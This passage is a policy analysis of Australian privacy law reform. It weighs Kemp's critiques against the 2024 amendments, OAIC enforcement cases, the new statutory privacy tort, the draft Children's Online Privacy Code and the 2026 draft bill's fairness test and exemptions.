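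Kemp also found gaps in the review's stricter proposals. One would have banned targeting based on sensitive information, but companies could dispute whether, for example, an interest in "rapid weight loss" is sensitive or just a reading habit. Another would have required consent for trading personal information unless the trade was reasonably necessary for an organisation's functions, but a data broker could claim that all of its trade met that exception.

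The main argument for targeted advertising is that it pays for free services. Meta and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) Australia, an industry body, wanted companies to be able to withdraw a service from people who opted out. The department rejected this because platforms can still show those people untargeted advertisements. Kemp thought the department should also have questioned whether services need targeting at all. She noted that many companies that use targeting, such as Amazon, eBay and subscription media, do not give their products away.

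That is a fair challenge, but it does not prove that targeting is unnecessary, because a service might survive a few users opting out but fail if most did. Whether targeting is necessary depends on how much less untargeted advertising earns, and Kemp's article gives no figure for this.

According to Mediaweek's *IAB Australia publishes response to the Privacy Act Review Report*, IAB Australia also argued that privacy law should cover the targeting of reasonably identifiable people, but that consumer and advertising law should deal with other harms. The government then only "noted" the proposed opt-out in September 2023. Anderson (2023) reports in *Industry's 'Sensible Wins' in Australia's Privacy Act Review Need Public Interest Rebuttal* that the Australian Association of National Advertisers called this a "sensible win".

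The 2026 draft revives the opt-out in a weaker form, and it gives Meta and the IAB part of what they wanted by allowing different terms for ad-funded services. It sets no minimum share of revenue that must come from advertising, so a shopping site that also sells targeted advertising space could probably use this allowance. Kemp's point about companies whose services are not free therefore applies to the draft too.

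The consent rule for trading data would change more, because it covers disclosures for direct marketing. The consultation paper gives cookies and pixels in automated advertising sales as examples. A pixel is a tiny image or piece of code that lets another company detect when someone visits a page. Rijo (2026) highlights this change for the advertising industry in *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels*. The draft also closes the loophole Kemp identified by dropping the exception for data trading that an organisation reasonably needs.

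Sharing data for advertising would therefore become largely opt-in, but a company could still use what it observes on its own service to target people without asking for their consent. That could favour the largest platforms, which observe the most and depend less on buying data from others. This would be awkward for Kemp, whose case begins with the power of those platforms.

The draft relies on consent for the collection of sensitive information and has no outright ban on targeting based on it. It extends the definition of sensitive information to tracking data that locates someone within 500 metres over time. Kemp and colleagues had asked for location tracking to be protected as sensitive information.

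### Objections to the test

Businesses can reasonably object that they will not know in advance what is fair, because they would have to weigh seven factors for each use of data without knowing how much each one counts. Allens expects the draft to be the most significant overhaul since the APPs began in 2014, so companies would also have to review practices built around the old rules.

IAB Australia wanted any fairness test to come with a "legitimate interests" provision. In European law, this lets a company use data without consent unless the interests of the people affected outweigh the company's reasons. The provision would give businesses a familiar model but not much more certainty, because it also involves weighing interests, and the draft already lets a company count its own benefits.

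The present Act is not very precise either. IIS Partners reports Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind's view that existing terms such as "reasonably necessary" and "lawful and fair" come close to the proposed test. For more than twenty years, Canada has also required companies to have purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Businesses can evidently operate under open standards. But if Kind is right, the test would add less protection for collection than its supporters suggest, and its larger effect would be on later uses and disclosures.

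The objection about enforcement is more serious for Kemp. Companies would apply the test to themselves first, and its meaning would become clear only through guidance, determinations and court cases. A&O Shearman's *New rules of engagement* notes that the draft has no direct right of action, so most of those cases would have to come from the regulator. Kemp's own work shows that companies have ignored the direct-collection rule for years without consequences, even though it is fairly specific. A rule that requires weighing seven factors is harder to enforce.

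Crompton and Shao have not decided whether the new framework is stronger or weaker overall than the APPs it replaces, and they warn that companies will try to game it. The draft would repeal the direct-collection rule that Kemp wanted the regulator to enforce. The department's reason is that organisations now routinely get data from other sources, a practice Kemp objects to. Under the draft, the source of the data would matter only in judging whether collecting it was fair.

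The fairness test is stronger than the current law where a company relies on dubious consent, sells data or draws inferences from it. It may be weaker where a company finds a new use for data it already holds. Suppose a retailer wants to use purchase histories to predict the highest price each customer would pay. Without consent or another exception, APP 6 now allows a new use only if it is related to the original purpose and customers would reasonably expect it. Under the draft, customers' expectations would be one of seven factors, and the connection to its business would count in the retailer's favour.

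The Attorney-General's portfolio promised that companies could no longer justify using data "for purposes Australians would never expect". The draft has no rule that strict. Parliament could add one by making reasonable expectation a requirement for new uses, with limited exceptions, and keeping the other factors as further safeguards.

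## Enforcement and Kemp's verdict on the 2024 amendments

A fairness test would change companies' behaviour only if someone could enforce it. Enforcement is currently mostly the OAIC's responsibility, and Kemp thinks people whose complaints it turns away have no useful alternative.

### How a complaint moves through the OAIC

A privacy complaint normally goes through these steps:

1. The person complains to the organisation and usually gives it 30 days to reply.
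2. If the reply does not settle the matter, the person complains to the OAIC, which charges nothing.
3. The OAIC makes preliminary inquiries and can decline to investigate, for example because it thinks the organisation has already dealt with the problem adequately.
4. If the OAIC continues, it usually tries to get the two sides to agree on a settlement.
5. If they do not agree, the Commissioner can investigate and make a determination, which may order an apology, a change of practice or compensation.
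6. If the organisation ignores the determination, the complainant or the Commissioner has to ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court hears the case afresh.

Kemp's main objection is to the third step. In a September 2024 article for The Conversation, Kemp points out that the OAIC decides whether to investigate or make a determination at all. A complainant can ask a tribunal to reconsider a determination, but not a refusal to investigate. The only way to challenge a refusal in court is judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the decision was lawful and does not decide the complaint.

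Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court orders information commissioner to pay costs for not investigating complaint*, describes the case of a man named Bilal, who had no lawyer. He complained about EML Group in March 2025, and six months later the OAIC refused to investigate. He went to the Federal Court, and in May 2026 the Commissioner agreed to orders that set the refusal aside and declared his complaint valid. Fourteen months after complaining, he had won only the right to have the OAIC consider his complaint properly. In an earlier case between Bilal and the Commissioner, another judge had sent a complaint back to the Commissioner because of procedural unfairness.

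Investigations can also take years. In 2026 the OAIC found that Optus had failed to protect customers who had asked for unlisted phone numbers. The OAIC had announced the investigation in August 2021, and the conduct had ended in 2019, according to Telecompaper's *Privacy watchdog finds Optus breached privacy obligations over White Pages*. iTnews' *Marathon OAIC investigation finds Optus breached 51,000 customers' privacy* reports that 51,000 customers were affected.

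Two slow cases do not show how the OAIC treats most complaints, and the American Express customer did get compensation. But someone without the time or confidence to go to court would have had to accept the refusal that Bilal overturned.

Kemp's 2022 article, *Strengthening Enforcement and Redress Under the Australian Privacy Act*, explains the problem more fully, attributing it to people's limited rights of redress and the OAIC's inadequate powers and funding. It contrasts the OAIC with the ACCC, which had begun suing companies for misleading customers about their data and had more success. But consumer law mainly covers what companies tell people, so a company that accurately describes a harmful practice may face little legal risk under it.

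### The direct right of action

The Privacy Act does give people one way to go to court themselves. They can seek an injunction, according to *Direct right of action*, a research memo the OAIC commissioned. An injunction may stop a company from continuing the conduct, but it does not compensate anyone for harm already done.

A direct right of action would let people seek compensation in court for breaches of the APPs, including careless ones. The ACCC considered such a right critical to making the Act effective. The OAIC also supported it, even though a regulator has some reason to defend its own role.

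The Review Report proposed a cautious version of the right to sue. People would first have taken their complaint to the OAIC or another dispute resolution body, and could have sued if that body found it couldn't get the two sides to settle. This would have kept the free route for most people while removing the OAIC's power to end a case by declining it.

Few people would sue over a single unwanted disclosure, because a lawyer would cost more than they could recover. The right to sue would matter most in class actions, where thousands of people with small losses sue together. Class actions also give businesses reason to fear the right, especially alongside an open-ended fairness test, because a company could face a large claim over a practice it thought was fair.

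The cautious version would not remove that risk, though private claims would also give the courts more chances to settle what the test means.

### The small business exemption

Even a direct right of action would not help someone whose data is held by an exempt small business. Kemp says small businesses make up about 95% of all businesses, and that most countries have no such exemption. The percentage overstates the gap, because a gardener with a list of phone numbers counts the same as a bank, and some small businesses, such as health service providers, are already covered.

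Kemp argues more convincingly that turnover is a poor guide to risk. Her example is real estate agents and rental platforms, which can have revenue below A$3 million and still collect identity documents, payslips and bank statements from every applicant. If an exempt agency leaves those files on an unsecured server, the renters have no claim under the APPs, and the OAIC generally cannot investigate.

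The government is hesitating because of the cost. A café owner would gain little from having to weigh seven factors before starting a mailing list. But Parliament could cover only small businesses that hold identity documents or large amounts of sensitive data, which would leave others, such as gardeners, exempt.

### The bill that Kemp reviewed

Kemp published two assessments of the first tranche in September 2024, both about the government's bill as introduced. The Conversation article concludes that the bill would not fundamentally change how organisations treat personal information. *Australia's long-delayed privacy reform Bill* (Kemp and Greenleaf, 2024) calls the bill "a meagre offering".

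| Measure | What it does | Kemp's judgement in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory tort | Lets people sue over a serious invasion of privacy that is intentional or reckless | Positive but belated, and no help where an organisation was negligent |
| Tiered penalties | Adds lower penalties for less serious breaches | No separate verdict |
| Children's Online Privacy Code | Requires the OAIC to write binding rules for online services that children are likely to use | Likely to take a long time, while people of all ages urgently need basic protection |
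| Doxxing offence | Makes it a crime to publish someone's personal details in a menacing or harassing way, with up to seven years in prison | Will not broadly improve how organisations treat data |
| Automated decisions | Requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use them | Among the bill's most significant changes, according to Kemp and Greenleaf |

The doxxing offence was not part of the review of the Privacy Act. The government added it after someone published the details of hundreds of Jewish members of an online support group. It may well help people whose details are published this way, but it is a criminal law about harassment and has little to do with how companies use customer data.

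Kemp and Greenleaf also count a dozen other useful changes, mainly to enforcement. For example, the OAIC can now hold public inquiries and has stronger powers to enter premises and seize evidence. A court that finds a company liable for a civil penalty can order it to compensate the people affected. The government can also list countries whose privacy laws are strong enough that companies can send data there more easily.

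Kemp lists five main omissions from the bill. It lacked a direct right of action, the fairness test, and the new definitions of consent and personal information, and it kept the small business exemption.

The Senate amended the bill, partly to revise the tort and its exemption for journalists, but added none of those five reforms. Kemp's verdict on the omissions therefore also applies to the 2024 Act. Parliament passed the bill eleven weeks after its introduction, although Kemp had expected a committee inquiry to delay it until 2025.

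### The statutory tort in court

The tort took effect on 10 June 2025. Someone can sue if a person or organisation intrudes on their private life, for example by filming them at home, or misuses information about them. As the law firm Bennett Philp sets out, the person suing (the plaintiff) must show that:

- someone in their position would reasonably have expected privacy
- the invasion was intentional or reckless
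- it was serious
- the public interest in their privacy outweighed any competing public interest, such as free speech

The plaintiff does not have to prove financial loss. The Act caps damages for distress and similar harm, together with any punitive damages, at A$478,550 or the maximum for such harm in defamation cases, whichever is greater.

Thomsons' *Privacy law in action* describes the first published ruling, *Kurraba Group v Williams*, from October 2025. A company and its chief executive alleged that a man had attacked them online while secretly demanding money to stop. He had also posted the chief executive's wedding photos. Judge Judith Gibson of the New South Wales District Court found the photos private and ordered him to take his material down. The order was interim, made because there was a serious question to be tried, and did not finally decide whether he was liable.

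In the next prominent case, Brittany Groth, the wife of a Victorian politician, sued the *Herald Sun* over articles about the start of the couple's relationship. The newspaper relied on the exemption for journalists, but the case settled in November 2025 without a ruling, and the paper apologised. In July 2026 the restaurateur Maurice Terzini sued the media company Nine and his former wife over reporting about his family.

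Leder and Ferrali, lawyers at Wotton Kearney who reviewed these cases in August 2026, conclude that the tort remains largely untested. They still call it "a significant recalibration of Australian privacy law", partly because it can apply to people and organisations that the APPs do not cover. A renter could therefore sue an exempt agency for deliberately publishing her file, but not for carelessly losing it.

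All three disputes are about publishing someone's private life, and none tests whether the tort can apply to a data broker. A broker sells profiles on purpose, so intention would be easy to prove. Seriousness would be harder, because a single sale of a shopping profile may do one person little visible harm. The Act also gives a defence where the plaintiff consented, expressly or by implication, and a broker could claim consent based on the same fine print that Kemp objects to under the Privacy Act.

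### The first penalties

In September 2024 Kemp wrote that no court had ever imposed a penalty under the Privacy Act. That was true for another thirteen months. On 8 October 2025 the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million over a cyberattack on its Medlab business in February 2022, in which hackers took data on more than 223,000 people. The OAIC's *Australian Clinical Labs ordered to pay penalties in relation to Medlab Pathology* breaks down the total:

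- A$4.2 million for failing to take reasonable steps to secure the data
- A$800,000 for failing to assess quickly and properly whether it had to report the breach
- A$800,000 for failing to notify the Commissioner as soon as practicable

The total comes to about A$26 for each person affected, and penalties of this kind go to the government, not to them. The court treated the security failure as more than 223,000 separate contraventions, each with a maximum penalty at the time of A$2.22 million, so the theoretical maximum was about A$495 billion. A maximum that high gives a judge no practical guidance, and Justice Halley set the amount largely by weighing the seriousness of the failures against the company's cooperation, apologies and admission of liability.

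Parliament had raised the maximum penalty in December 2022, too late to apply to this case. The maximum for each serious contravention is now the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained, or, if a court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of the company's turnover for the relevant period. The 2024 Act added penalties for breaches that are not serious. Previously, the OAIC could seek penalties for such breaches only if a company repeated them.

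The Medlab case also illustrates Kemp's point about negligence. Justice Halley found that the company had not taken enough care to manage the risk of an attack. The tort did not exist in 2022, and even today victims of a similar breach would probably have no claim under it, because it does not cover carelessness. With a direct right of action, they could sue over the failure to secure their data.

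MinterEllison's *Landmark decision* notes that the OAIC is seeking penalties in two larger cases, against Medibank and Optus, over breaches that each affected more than 9.5 million people. The OAIC sued Optus in August 2025, and the consumer group ACCAN (2025) welcomed the case as a clear message to the industry. Neither case appears to have led to a penalty yet. ACCAN also mentions a A$100 million penalty against Optus for unconscionable sales practices, in a case the ACCC brought under consumer law. That conduct was quite different, but the size of the penalty supports Kemp's view that companies have had more to fear from the ACCC than from the OAIC.

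The OAIC is clearly more active than it was when Kemp wrote. But these penalty cases are all about data security, where a company cannot rely on consent. None is about a company using data in a way its customers did not meaningfully agree to. The OAIC came closer to that issue with a review of privacy policies in selected sectors, which it planned for January 2026. Checking policies can make companies describe their practices better, but Kemp does not think better descriptions are enough.

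### Two deadlines in December 2026

The Children's Online Privacy Code is taking about as long as Kemp predicted. The OAIC published a draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 5 June. It must register the final version by 10 December, according to the OAIC's *Children’s Online Privacy Code*. No announcement of its registration had been found by early December. Mallesons' *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026) adds that the code may take effect after the registration deadline.

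The draft covers social media and many other online services that children are likely to use, but the OAIC lists health services as an exception. By default, a service could collect only what is strictly necessary from a child. It would need consent for further uses, and a parent would have to give that consent if the child is under 15. The consent would expire. Children could also ask a service to destroy their data.

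Kemp wants much of this for adults. The draft code also lets the OAIC test strict default settings before they apply more widely. Its weak point is that a service must take reasonable steps to find out its users' ages, which may mean collecting more data about everyone.

The rule on automated decisions starts at about the same time. The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC 2025) gives 11 December 2026 as the deadline for organisations to update their privacy policies. Mallesons says in its *Privacy Law Annual Update 2025* (2025) that many organisations need the long lead time to prepare.

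Regulators, journalists and researchers may find the disclosures useful, but most other people will not read the policies that contain them. If a rental platform used software to reject applicants, a rejected renter could learn this from the policy, but the rule would not entitle her to the reason for her rejection or to a human review.

### Whether staged reform was justified

The government argued that two stages would let it legislate the proposals it had firmly accepted while it consulted business and costed the rest. Staging is a reasonable way to handle the small business exemption, which affects a very large number of firms. It also gave the OAIC new powers and individuals a new right to sue much sooner than a single large bill would have. The ACC's bulletin for company lawyers cites the tort and the "empowered regulator" as reasons to fix weak privacy practices.

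The argument is weaker for some of the reforms the government postponed. The new definition of consent largely restates the OAIC's existing guidelines, so it is hard to see why it needed two more years of consultation. Kemp and Greenleaf doubted that a second bill would become law before the 2025 election, and they were right. Companies that relied on implied consent in 2024 can still do so.

The Act was a useful first step for enforcement, but Kemp's criticism of it as a reform of data practices still stands. The OAIC can make only limited use of stronger powers where the rules permit the conduct.

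### Gaps in the 2026 draft bill

The Attorney-General's Department's 2026 draft bill would make some rules easier to enforce. The Medlab penalties depended partly on whether the company had notified the Commissioner "as soon as practicable". Under the draft, an organisation would have 72 hours to notify the Commissioner after becoming aware of reasonable grounds to believe that a serious breach has happened, and could face a civil penalty for missing the deadline. Its first statement could be incomplete if it explained why. It would also have to take reasonable steps to reduce the harm to the people affected.

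Without a direct right of action in the draft, someone harmed by a breach of the fairness test could not sue for compensation on that ground. Unless the government also increases the OAIC's funding, the regulator will have to choose even more carefully which complaints to pursue.

The draft would keep the small business exemption. Small firms that trade in data without consent already don't qualify for it, and the draft would expressly exclude those that disclose data for direct marketing. A small rental agency would have to follow the whole Act if it passed applicants' details to a marketing partner without asking them, but not if it only stored their documents badly.

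A small firm that buys personal information would still be exempt from the Act if the people concerned had consented. A small data broker could therefore use consent to avoid the whole Act, including the fairness test. Parliament could close that gap by covering every business that trades in personal information, regardless of turnover or consent.
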